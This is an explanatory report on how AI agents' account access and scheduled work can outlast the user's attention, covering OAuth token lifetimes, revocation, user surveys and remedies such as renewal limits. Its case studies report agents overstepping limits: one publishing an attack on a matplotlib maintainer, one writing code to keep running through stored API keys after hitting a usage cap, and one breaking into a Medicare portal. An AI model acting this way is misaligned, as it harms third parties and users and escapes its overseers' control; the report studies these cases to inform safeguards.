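She knew that the agent would wake while she was away, so she did not have a false-stop belief, but she couldn't know in advance what it would do. She had also connected an email tool so that the agent could write to pen pals, partly because she wanted it to have letters she would not read. The agent used the tool only a few times, but its messages went to real people. Telling her that the agent was still active would have changed nothing, because she already knew and had chosen not to look.

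## Whether an agent's access ends with its task

An agent usually keeps its access to an account after finishing the task that needed it. The common method of granting access does not tie the permission to any task, so the access lasts until it expires or somebody cancels it. Most of the evidence comes from technical standards and account providers' documentation, which describe what should happen. One study compared what users remembered granting with what their accounts contained, but it covered ordinary apps rather than agents.

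### What happens when the user clicks "Allow"

Most large online services let outside programs into users' accounts through a standard called OAuth. Before OAuth, users typically had to give such a program their password. Hardt (2012) notes in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that the program had to store the password, that the user could not limit what the program did or how long it had access, and that the user could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too.

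OAuth gives each program its own credentials instead. In Hardt's example, a user lets a printing service fetch photos from a photo-sharing site without telling it the password. An agent that tidies a mailbox gets its access in much the same way:

1. The agent's program sends the user to the mail provider's own website, where the user signs in. The program never receives the password.
2. The provider shows a consent screen, which lists the permissions the program has requested, such as reading mail or deleting it. OAuth calls these permissions scopes.
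3. If the user clicks "Allow", the provider sends the program a code, which the program exchanges for an access token and often a refresh token.
4. The program attaches the access token to each request it makes to the mailbox.
5. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one. The user does not have to be present.

None of these steps refers to a particular task. The user may click "Allow" thinking only of Friday's messy inbox, but the grant would also cover something the agent does in the same mailbox three months later.

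### How long access can last without the user

OAuth sets no time limit on refresh tokens. The original OAuth text describes them only as "typically long-lasting", as Watson (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a newer version of the draft standard mentioned earlier. Many providers have since shortened the tokens' lifetimes, partly because mail and health data seem too sensitive for indefinite access.

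Microsoft's documentation from April 2026 gives refresh tokens a default lifetime of 90 days, or 24 hours for apps that run entirely inside a web page. A program gets a new refresh token each time it uses its current one. Google's limit is six months without use. Nango, which sells software for connecting apps to other services, reports the same rule.

Limits like these mainly remove access that no program is using. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, published by the internet's main standards body, the IETF, recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity and lets each provider choose the period. A token is inactive if the program has not used it, whether or not the user remembers the program. Google's access tokens usually last an hour, so a program that checks a mailbox every hour needs a new one for almost every run. Each renewal counts as use of the refresh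 token.

An agent that stopped for good on Friday would therefore lose its Gmail access after about six months, while a forgotten job that still runs every hour could keep its access for years. This is an inference from the providers' rules, but it means that expiry for lack of use protects users least when they wrongly believe an agent has stopped.

A fixed end date works in both cases. In Watson's example, a user grants access for 10 days, and the provider also requires the program to use its refresh token at least once every 7 days. A program that renews on day 2 gets another 7 days, but one that renews on day 7 gets only 3, because the grant ends on day 10. A program that first tries to renew on day 8 is too late. An hourly job would never reach the 7-day limit but would still lose access on day 10.

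### What still works after a ten-minute task

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a Gmail inbox once. The agent runs on its company's server and also has a phone app. The user clicks "Allow" at 3:00 on Friday, and the agent finishes at 3:10. Its access token expires at 4:00. Its refresh token stays valid until it has gone unused for six months, unless something cancels it first.

The table shows what would happen if the user did one of several things at 3:30 and nothing else.

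| At 3:30, the user | Access token | Refresh token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Works until 4:00 | Works until six months pass without use | Google; Unified.to |
| Deletes the chat | Probably works until 4:00 | Probably still works | Inference from how OAuth works |
| Deletes the phone app | Works until 4:00 unless the company cancels it | Still works unless the company cancels it | Inference from the OAuth standards |
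| Changes the Google password | Cancelled, but a mail connection that is already open may last until 4:00 | Cancelled | Google |
| Disconnects Gmail in the agent's settings | Depends on what the company does | Depends on what the company does | Inference from the OAuth standards |
| Removes the agent's access in the Google account | Cancelled | Cancelled | Nango |

Deleting the chat removes the conversation from the agent company's records, but the mail provider stores the agent's permission to use the mailbox. The company could cancel its tokens whenever a user deletes a chat, although that would also cut off every other chat that uses the same mailbox.

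Deleting the phone app removes software from the phone, but this agent's tokens are on a server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that an app can send to a provider to cancel its own tokens. It suggests doing so when a user logs out or uninstalls the app, to prevent valid grants that the user does not know about. However, the standard does not require apps to send this request, and an app may have no chance to send one while it is being deleted.

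When a user disconnects Gmail in the agent's settings, the company may ask Google to cancel the tokens, or it may only delete its own copies. Either would stop this agent from opening the mailbox. But if the company only deletes its copies, the grant remains in the user's Google account, and any remaining copy of the refresh token, such as one in a backup, could still work. A user can't tell from the word "Disconnected" which has happened.

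Removing the agent's access in the Google account is the most reliable choice in the table because it does not depend on the agent's company. However, it can't recover messages the agent has already copied.

### Changing a password and signing out

Some users may change their password to end an agent's access. This made sense when programs used the password itself, as Hardt describes. Under OAuth a program has its own tokens, and a password change cancels them only if the provider has set up its system to do so. The IETF allows providers to cancel refresh tokens after a password change or a logout, but does not require it.

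Google cancels tokens that give access to mail when the user changes their password. It announced this rule in 2016, in *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation*, so older advice about mail apps may be wrong. A refresh token that covers only the calendar still works after a password change, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a help page from Nylas, a company that connects apps to mail and calendars. Google also exempts programs built on Apps Script, its tool for automating tasks in Google products, even if they read mail.

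If an agent has separate grants for Gmail and the calendar, a password change could end its access to the mail but not to the calendar. A user who tests the change by asking the agent to read an email would see it fail and might conclude that the agent had lost all access.

Microsoft's rules depend on where the program runs and how the user signed in. The table below covers users who sign in with a password. Microsoft calls an "app on a server" a confidential client, meaning a program that can securely store its own credentials. Many cloud agents probably belong in that column.

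| Event | Login cookie | Refresh token of an app on the user's device | Refresh token of an app on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |
| The user changes the password | Cancelled | Cancelled | Still valid |
| The user signs out through single sign-out | Cancelled | Still valid | Still valid |
| The user revokes their refresh tokens | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled |

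Single sign-out is meant to end a user's logins to several connected services at once. It leaves every refresh token in the table valid, though users could easily mistake it for a complete exit. An agent on a server could keep working in a user's account even after the user has signed out and changed the password.

If an administrator resets a password in the Azure portal, the server app's token remains valid, but if the administrator does it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center, Microsoft cancels the token. Few users could guess this, and many administrators may not know it. Microsoft published the same table of rules in July 2025, so they have been stable.

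### Why a cancelled token can keep working

Cancelling a token does not always take effect immediately. Whether it does depends on how the service that receives the token checks it.

Some access tokens are only reference numbers. Each time an agent presents one, the service checks with the issuer that it is still valid, so a cancelled token fails the next time the agent uses it. Other access tokens are self-contained. They hold the permission, the expiry time and a digital signature that proves who issued them. The service can check the signature and the time without contacting the issuer, which saves a message for every request, but a cancelled token still passes these checks until it expires.

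A self-contained access token can keep working until it expires, even if the user cancels the grant earlier. If the agent gets a one-hour token at 3:00 and the user cancels the grant at 3:30, the token can work for another 30 minutes. In the worst case, the agent renews its token just before the user cancels and can continue for almost the full hour. It can't continue after that because the provider will reject its refresh token when it asks for another access token.

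Short token lifetimes limit how long access can continue after someone tries to end it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* gives this as a reason for refusing to extend its one-hour tokens. If somebody stole an eight-hour token, the ministry could not end the user's session until the token expired. The ministry tells developers to use refresh tokens instead, so that users do not have to sign in again every hour.

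A service can avoid the delay if its servers share information about cancelled tokens. When Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the standard in 2013, there was no common way to do this. Google can cancel access tokens early, as it does after a password change. But a mail program already connected to Gmail through IMAP, a common method for reading mail, can stay connected until its token expires.

Even after a provider accepts a request to cancel a token, the cancellation may take time to reach all of its servers. If the provider replies that its service is temporarily unavailable, the program has to assume that the token still exists, and it can try again later. A careless program might instead tell the user that it has disconnected. This example is hypothetical, but the stop tool in Claude Code did report success while a process was still running.

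Microsoft does not cancel a refresh token when a program exchanges it for a new one, and tells developers to delete the old one securely. Some other providers cancel each refresh token as soon as the program uses it, a practice called rotation. If somebody later presents the old token, the provider knows two copies are in use and cancels the current one as well. This stops a thief, but it also cuts off the real agent until the user approves it again.

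A user or company that has lost track of an agent's tokens might prefer to cancel them all at once. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a standard way for a company's security software to request that a provider cancel all of one user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. The proposal was still a draft in February 2026.

### Login cookies and API keys

An agent that controls a browser can also use an account without going through a consent screen, because it can act on any website where that browser is signed in. When a user signs in, the website stores a cookie in the browser. This is a string that the browser sends back with each later request so that the site recognises the user. In Shome and colleagues' study, the participants who signed in to websites through the "Take Over" function gave the agent access in this way.

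A cookie usually lets the agent do almost everything the user could do on that site, whereas an OAuth grant is limited to its scopes. The site may also be unable to tell the agent's clicks from the user's. The agent would therefore probably not appear in the account's list of connected apps, although the browser might appear in a list of signed-in devices.

Closing a tab does not normally delete the cookies that keep an agent signed in to a website. If the browser runs on a company's server, the cookies are stored there, so clearing the browsing data on a laptop does not affect them. They last until they expire, the agent's company deletes them, or the website cancels them. Signing out of a website in the agent's browser should also end the agent's access to that site. These points are based on how browsers work, not on tests of particular agents.

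Access to one account may give an agent access to many others. Single sign-on lets a person use one account, such as a Google account, to sign in to an unrelated shop or game. The shop then sets its own cookie, which may remain valid after the person logs out of Google. In Balash and colleagues' study of Google users, described below, people who used Google's single sign-on had linked an average of 13 services to their account. An agent using a browser signed in to Google could probably open many of those services without a password.

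Coding agents often use API keys or personal access tokens, which are strings that a user creates in a service's settings and copies into the agent's configuration. An API key typically identifies an account or project to a service, while a personal access token lets a program act as a particular user. Neither needs a refresh token, because the string stays valid until someone cancels it or it reaches its expiry date, if it has one.

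Uninstalling the agent may leave such a key in a file on the computer. Deleting the file removes that copy, but the service will still accept the key from anyone who has it. To end the access, the user has to cancel the key in the settings of the service that issued it. How long a key lasts and how a password change affects it vary between services, so a user can't assume that a key behaves like a Google or Microsoft token.

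### When access ends before the work does

An agent can also lose its access while the user is still relying on it. People who build their own agents are especially likely to run into one of Google's limits. If a developer's project is open to outside users but still marked "Testing", its refresh tokens expire after seven days, unless they cover only basic details such as a name and email address. A mailbox agent set up on a Friday would stop working the following Friday.

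Google also limits each user to 100 refresh tokens per app. If the app gets one more, Google cancels the oldest without warning. Someone who connects the same agent from many machines could cut off the first machine by adding a new one.

Company policies can end access sooner. Administrators of Google Cloud, Google's service for renting computers and storage, can require users to sign in again after a set period of 1 to 24 hours. Google warns developers not to run long jobs on a server with a user's own login, since nobody will be there to sign in when the period ends. An agent working overnight with its user's login may therefore stop a few hours after the user goes to bed.

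The agent's program can often detect that it has lost access but not why. According to Unified.to, Google returns the same error, "invalid_grant", whether the user removed the app, an administrator blocked it or the token expired. Unified.to recommends asking the user to reconnect. A user who has left may not read that request and may continue to believe that the agent is checking the mailbox. A user who removed access on purpose might get the same request and restore access by clicking through it. Watson thinks an unexpected expiry will most affect people who use background apps, and suggests that apps warn their users in advance.

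### What users know about the access they have granted

The most direct evidence about what users know comes from Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*. In March and April 2021, the researchers asked 432 Google users whether they remembered giving an outside app access to their account, and 52% did. For a second survey, 214 participants installed a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their account, so the researchers could compare what people remembered with the access they had actually granted.

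Many people had forgotten granting access. Of the 95 returning participants who had answered "no" or "unsure" when asked whether they had ever granted such access, 52 had at least one app with access. Overall, 143 of the 214 participants had at least one such app. Those 143 had a median of three, and one person had 49. The apps had had access for a median of 142 days, and the oldest grant was almost seven years old.

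The extension showed each of these 143 people up to three of their apps: the newest, the oldest and one at random. A third of them could not remember authorising at least one of the apps. About half had not known that at least one of the apps could use data in their Google account. These gaps are different, because someone may remember clicking "Allow" without understanding that the app still has access.

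Participants remembered authorising 81% of the oldest apps and 74% of the newest. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that people forget their oldest grants first. Participants often still used the oldest apps, which may explain why they remembered them.

About 80% of participants with apps rarely or never reviewed their grants. After seeing the list, 43% wanted to remove at least one app. After adjusting for other factors, the odds of wanting to remove an app were about a sixth as high if the participant had used it in the past month. The study did not measure how many people went on to remove any apps.

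Some participants had also believed that deleting an app from their phone would end its access. "I was unaware these permissions were still on the app," said one, who had deleted it. Another had removed a fitness app and saw no reason for it to keep its permissions. This is close to the belief that an agent's access ends when the user removes it. The researchers describe "a number of" such comments but give no count, so the study doesn't show how common the belief is.

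The researchers recruited the participants, who were mostly under 35, through a website for paid surveys. They also warn that participants may have exaggerated their awareness or their intention to remove apps to make a good impression. If so, users in general may know even less about their grants than the figures suggest.

Part of this evidence applies to agents because an agent that connects to Gmail through OAuth gets the same kind of grant as a calendar app or a game, and the user has to remember to remove it. Some agent users will probably forget a grant or assume that deleting an app cancels it.

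The percentages apply much less well to agents. The most common permission in the study was for activity in Google's game service, and someone might well remember giving an agent control of their mailbox better than they remember connecting a game. But agents can connect to many services at once, so their users have more to keep track of. The study also did not cover API keys or the logins saved in an agent's browser. Salerno and colleagues' more recent study of permission decisions does not report a rate of forgotten grants either.

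How recently someone has used a program may also be a worse guide for agents than for ordinary apps. People can judge whether they still need a calendar app by whether they have opened it lately. But an agent may run an hourly job that uses a mailbox every day, even though its user has not opened the agent for months. Another agent may have a valid token that it never uses. In 2021, Google's list did not show when an app had last used its access. Nineteen participants asked for a record of app use or data access, and one wanted to see whether an app was using their data "even when I have not used the app in a while".

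More than 90% of the 214 participants said they would like an email reminder to review their apps at least once a year, and most of these preferred one every month. A majority, 53%, wanted apps to ask for approval each time they used the account. An agent that checks a mailbox every hour would then have to ask 24 times a day, including several times while the user is asleep. The participants were thinking of apps they used themselves, so their answers do not show that they would accept such requests from an agent they had asked to work in their absence.

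## How a mistaken belief leads to unnoticed actions

A user who wrongly thinks an agent has stopped may come to no harm, for example if the agent only reads a few more messages and then runs out of work. The mistake matters when it leads to an unnoticed action, which is a change that the responsible person does not learn of in time to prevent or easily undo. No study appears to have followed anyone from the belief to such an action, so the link between them is an inference. It can currently be tested only against individual cases, most of which come from users' reports, company statements and journalism.

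### Five premises

Take again the user who shuts the laptop on Friday while an agent checks a mailbox every hour. The argument that this can end badly has five premises:

1. Something can still act. The provider's server keeps the schedule and starts the agent each hour.
2. Its access is still valid. The mail provider accepts the agent's tokens.
3. The user believes otherwise, and so does not check. They think that shutting the laptop ended the job.
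4. No message about the agent's work reaches the user, or the user ignores it.
5. The action has an effect that grows or that nobody can undo. The agent misfiles more messages every day, or deletes some for good.

Making any one of these false is enough to break the argument, but each safeguard leaves something in place.

| Premise | A safeguard that removes it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
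| Something can still act | An expiry date on the job | A thief can use a token that is still valid |
| Its access is still valid | A grant that ends with the task | The job still starts, costs money and can act wherever else it has access |
| The user believes otherwise | A notice on closing the window that the job will continue | The user reads the notice and later forgets the job |
| No message reaches the user | A report after each run | The user stops reading the reports |
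| The effect grows or is permanent | Permission to read but not to change | Each run still costs money, and the agent still sees private mail |

The first premise is false for many agents. A plain Claude Code session, for example, ends when its terminal closes, so the argument applies mainly to cloud tasks, background sessions and scheduled jobs. The argument also doesn't cover a person with a stolen token, who can act when no agent is running.

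Unused access eventually expires, but this rarely ends a job that is still running, because the job keeps renewing its own tokens.

One objection to the fourth premise is that most products eventually send the user something, if only a bill, but it may come too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that cloud providers' alerts lag roughly a day behind actual spending, and that this pattern recurs in cases where an agent or a leaked credential runs up thousands of dollars in charges.

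The fifth premise looks weak when applied to a mailbox but is harder to dismiss when applied to spending. Most mailbox checks change nothing, and a user can move a misfiled message back. But even a run that changes nothing costs money because it uses the model, and the user usually can't get that money back.

The third premise is the most doubtful. People also leave agents unchecked because they have forgotten about them or don't care what the agents do, and neither reason requires a false belief. An unchecked agent can do the same damage in all these cases, so the argument would still hold if "the user does not check" replaced the third premise.

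### An estimate of unnoticed changes

A rough estimate multiplies the runs per day by the share of runs that change something and by the days until discovery. Suppose that an hourly job changes something in 5% of its runs and that its user discovers it after 21 days. The share and the delay are assumptions, since nobody appears to have measured either. The result is

24 × 0.05 × 21 ≈ 25 changes.

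Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumed job | Runs per day | Share that change something | Days until discovery or expiry | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 24 | 5% | 21 | 25 |
| Hourly, with a seven-day expiry | 24 | 5% | 7 | 8 |
| Hourly, discovered after one day | 24 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Every 30 minutes | 48 | 5% | 21 | 50 |
| Daily | 1 | 5% | 21 | 1 |
| Hourly, with permission only to read | 24 | 0% | 21 | 0 |

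The 30-minute interval is realistic. United Nations University describes it as the default in OpenClaw, where the agent reads a checklist at each wake-up and either messages the user or quietly confirms that nothing needs doing.

An agent may change something even if the user soon discovers that it is still running. If each run independently has a 5% chance of changing something, the chance of at least one change in the first 24 runs is about 71%. Real runs are unlikely to be independent, though. For example, the first run on a messy mailbox may move hundreds of messages and leave little for later runs to do.

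The estimate also treats the delay as fixed, although a change often alerts the user. If the user instead has a 10% chance of noticing each change, the agent makes ten changes on average, including the one the user notices. The hourly job would take about eight days to make them and the daily job about 200. Running the job less often would spread the changes out without reducing their average number, while raising the chance of noticing each one to 50% would cut the average to two.

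### Bills from agents that should have stopped

Unexpected bills are the easiest cases to find because the user eventually sees the charge. Two of the clearest cases involve Google's Deep Research, an agent that researches a question and writes a report.

In the forum thread *Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a user describes trying a preview version on a document of about 65,000 tokens. They set a spending cap of €1 and later raised it to €8. Their attempts ended in errors and showed no charge, so they deleted an old chat, turned off the API key and concluded that the model was not ready. Four days later, an email about the spending cap prompted them to check, and they found a bill of €138.

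This user reasonably believed that the agent had stopped, because the screen showed a failure. They infer that one run continued for 92 hours. The bill covered more than 26 million input tokens, or about 400 times the length of the document, which fits their guess that the agent kept rereading it. Google may have recorded the charges late, however, so the bill does not establish how long the agent ran. Another user in the thread reported paying for a series of queries that never finished.

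*I Pressed Stop, Deep Research Pressed Continue* is a user's account of waiting about a quarter of an hour, seeing errors, pressing Stop and closing the chat. The next morning, the user found a charge of £187.74. A Google employee replied that the charge looked wrong and asked for details to check against the logs. The thread does not include the result, so it is unclear whether the agent kept running.

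The Cursor thread *AI agent triggered itself when I was at lunch* has better evidence. An agent asked its user questions that the user could not answer without consulting their architect. The user left the questions open, and the Mac went to sleep during the break. The agent then resumed without an answer and used 24.1 million tokens, 40% of the user's premium allowance. Cursor's staff attributed this to a known fault in which a session interrupted partway through a turn can resume after the computer wakes. The chat had no timestamps, so the user could not work out what the agent had done.

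The largest of these bills came from a forgotten task. In *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*, procrastinator_eng describes telling Claude Code to check some proposed code changes every 30 minutes, then writes, "I forgot about it." The loop ran 46 times over 26 hours, until an email arrived about the usage limit. Even then, the usage dashboard showed only a fraction of the cost because it lagged by several days.

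Costs can grow even when an agent only checks things. According to the user, each run sent the whole conversation to the model again, and the conversation kept growing, to about 800,000 tokens. Anthropic charges less for text it has processed recently and still has in temporary storage. The user said that storage lasted about five minutes, so they paid the higher rate for the entire conversation at every half-hourly run.

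The $6,000 figure comes from the user and includes a long analytics session they had also left open. They later added that loops had been running in several sessions at once, so "one command" is misleading. The account is better evidence that the user forgot what was running than of the exact cost.

A usage limit may not stop an agent either. The OpenAI forum post *My codex session hit its subscription limit* describes a coding agent that reached the limit and then wrote a program to continue through a paid API, which cost $453 in one day. The program used access the user had set up earlier, through OpenAI and Google API keys stored in the same file.

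Some people know the agent is working and still run up costs. In *Background Agent Still Running After 14+ Hours*, a Cursor user watches the token count rise and asks whether to end the run. Fortune (2026) describes a chief executive, Jenkins, who was writing code with Claude from his phone at dinner. His account automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out. He knew the agent was running but did not notice the spending until he saw the total.

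The best-known story of agents running unnoticed is too unreliable to use as evidence. freeCodeCamp describes four agents that ran for eleven days in late 2025 and cost $47,000. Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* gives the same sum for 23 agents that ran for 72 hours in spring 2026. No primary source has been found for either account.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent made a public accusation while its operator paid little attention. Using a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, the agent had submitted a small improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) recorded at the time that the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. The post was about 1,100 words long.

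The operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The agent was an OpenClaw instance running on a separate virtual machine. It had its own accounts, so it needed no access to the operator's personal data. The operator had told it to create scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions on GitHub, proposing code and responding to comments.

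The operator knew the agent was running. They had told it to keep a blog so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it did report a comment, they usually told it to respond without asking. They say they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They also say that when the agent later reported negative feedback, they replied only "you should act more professional". They kept the agent running for six days after the post, and The Decoder notes that they have not explained why.

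Nobody can verify this account, because the operator is anonymous and the only independent activity records come from GitHub. According to The Shamblog, those records show the agent working day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

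If the operator's account is true, the third premise does not hold, because the operator already knew the agent was still active. The fourth premise holds only because the operator discouraged messages and mostly ignored those that came. Shambaugh, the target, responded publicly the same day, but he could not switch the agent off. The fifth premise also holds. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent.

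### Thefts through an AI product's access

The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 show what can happen when the wrong person uses access that still works. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, and its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected it to customers' other software. Intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole those tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

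From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and customer records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Wiz reports that the thieves also opened a few Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August.

Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began, and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. But the notice did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 26 August, Google publicly warned that tokens had been stolen.

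There is no record of what the customers believed about Drift's access. Many were probably still using the product, in which case the access was neither forgotten nor left over from a finished task. A customer who checked on the chat agent might have seen it working normally.

The Vercel incident of April 2026 followed a similar course. Trend Micro traces it to malware that infected Context.ai, the maker of the AI office product, in about February. Context.ai identified and blocked an intruder in its cloud systems in March. According to The Hacker News, it became clear only later that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April, about two months after the infection.

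Vega's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) explains that the intruder used existing permissions, so nobody at Vercel had to click "Allow" again. The intruder used the employee's account to reach settings that Vercel's customers had stored without marking them as sensitive.

Vercel's bulletin, reproduced in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*, describes Context.ai as a tool "used by a Vercel employee", which doesn't make clear whether the employee still used it. Context.ai stated that Vercel was not its customer, so the people responsible for Vercel's security may not have known about the grant. Both thefts are good evidence for the second premise, but they don't support the third.

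### A late discovery without a mistaken user

The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, shows that an agent's action can go unnoticed for weeks even when nobody is mistaken about whether the agent is running. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

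OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Its staff opened the message almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

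No user appears to have closed a window and assumed that this agent had stopped. OpenAI presumably knew that its evaluation and training runs were active but did not see what this one had done. The second premise also fails because the agent had no valid access to the non-public data and got in through a flaw in the portal. The case does share the fourth premise with the others. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

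### False belief or forgetting

The main objection to the argument is that most unnoticed actions go unnoticed because users forget or don't care. The table lists what is known about eight of the cases.

| Case | What could act | Access it used | What the responsible person believed | Who noticed | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research, failed run | Possibly the agent | A paid Google account | It had failed | The user, after an email | Four days |
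| Deep Research, after Stop | Possibly the agent | A paid Google account | It had stopped | The user, from the charge | The next morning |
| Cursor at lunch | The agent | The user's Cursor account | It was waiting for answers | The user, from the usage log | Not stated |
| Claude Code loop | The agent | The user's Claude account | Nothing; the user forgot it | The user, after an email | About 26 hours |
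| matplotlib | The agent | Its own accounts | It was running | The target | The same day |
| Salesloft Drift | Thieves | Customers' Salesforce accounts and some mailboxes | Not on record | Salesloft, then Google | 12 days to the first notice |
| Vercel | An intruder | An employee's Google account | Not on record | Not clear | About two months from infection to disclosure |
| Medicare | The agent | None; it broke in | No sign of a mistake | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |

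Three of the eight people or groups believed that an agent had stopped or paused when, at least by their own account, it had not. One forgot, one knew the agent was running but did little to supervise it, and the other three cases show no mistaken belief. The objection is therefore partly right, because an action can go unnoticed without a false belief. But the cases don't show that forgetting explains most of them.

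The three false beliefs are also unusual because these users had not misunderstood how their products were meant to work. One saw an error message, one pressed Stop and one left an agent waiting for answers, and each could reasonably expect the work to end or pause. If their accounts are right, the software was at fault, and a better explanation of what closing a window does would not have helped them.

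None of the eight cases clearly involves a user who closes the window of an agent that is working as designed, wrongly assumes that this has stopped it, and later finds the damage. The closest is the Replit user who left the workspace and saw charges rise, but it is unclear whether that agent was still running.

Such cases may be rare. They may also be harder to find than cases that produce a bill, because users eventually see the bill but may never notice a misfiled email. Even a bill may reveal little, as with the nine-day exchange between two OpenClaw agents. Users' reports could also be skewed the other way, since someone who wants a refund has a reason to blame the product for a job they forgot.

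### Who has had to answer for it

Users have often had to pay at least part of the bill that an agent ran up after they left. Google's billing support offered a partial refund to the user with the €138 bill but would not waive the last €18 or so, saying that managing the API was "a shared responsibility". The user also lost the €8 already in the account.

Cursor's staff agreed on the forum that the agent should not have resumed during lunch, and said the fault was theirs. The company's refund team still refused to return the money, "whether the usage was intentional or not", explaining that Cursor has to pay the model's provider for the tokens either way. The evidence for both refusals is the users' own accounts of their correspondence.

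The operator of the matplotlib agent apologised but remained anonymous, so they are hard to hold responsible. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. He argues for rules that would make operators liable for their agents and make each agent traceable to its owner.

OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend" on Australian government websites. The Medicare breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The published accounts of these cases mention no court ruling or fine for anything an agent did after its user left.

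## Ways to make an agent's work and access end on time

A user who has forgotten a job, or who wrongly believes it is over, has no reason to end it. Some remedies therefore end the work or access unless somebody renews it, while others try to correct the user's belief. Products already include several of these remedies, but the evidence for them comes mainly from documentation, design proposals and software tests, not from studies of users.

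| Remedy | How it works | Mistake it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | The job lapses unless the user confirms it at set intervals | Forgetting and false-stop beliefs | A wanted job may lapse, leaving a false-run belief |
| Limit on runs or spending | The job stops after a set number of runs or a set sum | Forgetting a fast or expensive job | Work may stop halfway |
| Pause on silence | The agent waits if the user doesn't answer | Assuming that an unanswered agent will do nothing | Wanted work stalls |
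| Task-bound access | Credentials stop working when the task ends | Assuming that access ends with the work | Somebody has to define the end of the task |
| Closing prompt | The product shows what will continue | False-stop beliefs | Users may stop reading it |
| One list of active work | The user can see every job in one place | Forgetting and both false beliefs | Companies have to share information |
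| Stop report | The product shows what ended and what may not have | Assuming that Stop ended everything | Some services offer no way to check |

### Work that ends unless somebody renews it

Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argues for a default limit in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview about his article in The Atlantic. Many services stop unless the customer keeps paying, so each payment is a chance to reconsider, and the payments also show who is responsible. An owner who pays for an agent in advance doesn't get these chances. Somebody could buy ten years of computing, or set aside $500 for agents to harass a person online, and the agents would continue after their owner had "forgotten their grudge".

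Zittrain's remedy comes from how the internet handles lost data. Each packet carries a limit, called its time to live, on how many times routers may pass it on. A router that receives a packet at its limit discards it, so a misdirected packet can't circulate forever. Zittrain proposes that an agent should similarly halt after a certain number of steps until a person restarts it. Some agents could have higher limits, but a visible label allowing a million steps would give other people a reason to ask what the agent was for.

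The comparison between agents and network packets is weakest on enforcement. Every router on a packet's path can check the packet's limit, but an agent's steps may take place on a model provider's server, the user's computer and several outside services, and the full set of steps isn't visible from any of them. The company that runs the agent's loop could count the steps, but people who host their own agents could remove the counter.

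Requiring an owner to renew an agent's access also does little if the agent can run without the owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction, imagines agents that live on a blockchain and continue after their owners die, lose their keys or abandon them. It points out that today's oversight and liability depend on a link to an owner. The scenario is speculative, but someone other than the owner would need the power to end such an agent.

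Engineers already limit access in a similar way. Zhu and Wang describe leases, which give a right for a fixed term, and credentials that expire unless a controlling program keeps renewing them. These work well when the controlling program has crashed, but they do little about a forgotten job, because a program that is still working will keep renewing the lease. A lease will end forgotten jobs only if a person has to renew it.

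### Choosing a renewal interval

Suppose an agent checks a mailbox every hour, and the job continues only if the user confirms it at set intervals. A short interval limits how long a forgotten job can run, but it also means more confirmation requests, and the user might miss one and end a job they still want.

If the user forgets the job at a random point in an interval, it runs for half an interval longer on average. Suppose another user wants the same job for 90 days and has a 5% chance of missing each request, independently of the others. With n requests, the chance that the job lapses too early is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The 5% is an assumption.

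| Renewal interval | Average runs after the user forgets | Most runs after the user forgets | Requests during a wanted 90-day job | Chance that the wanted job lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
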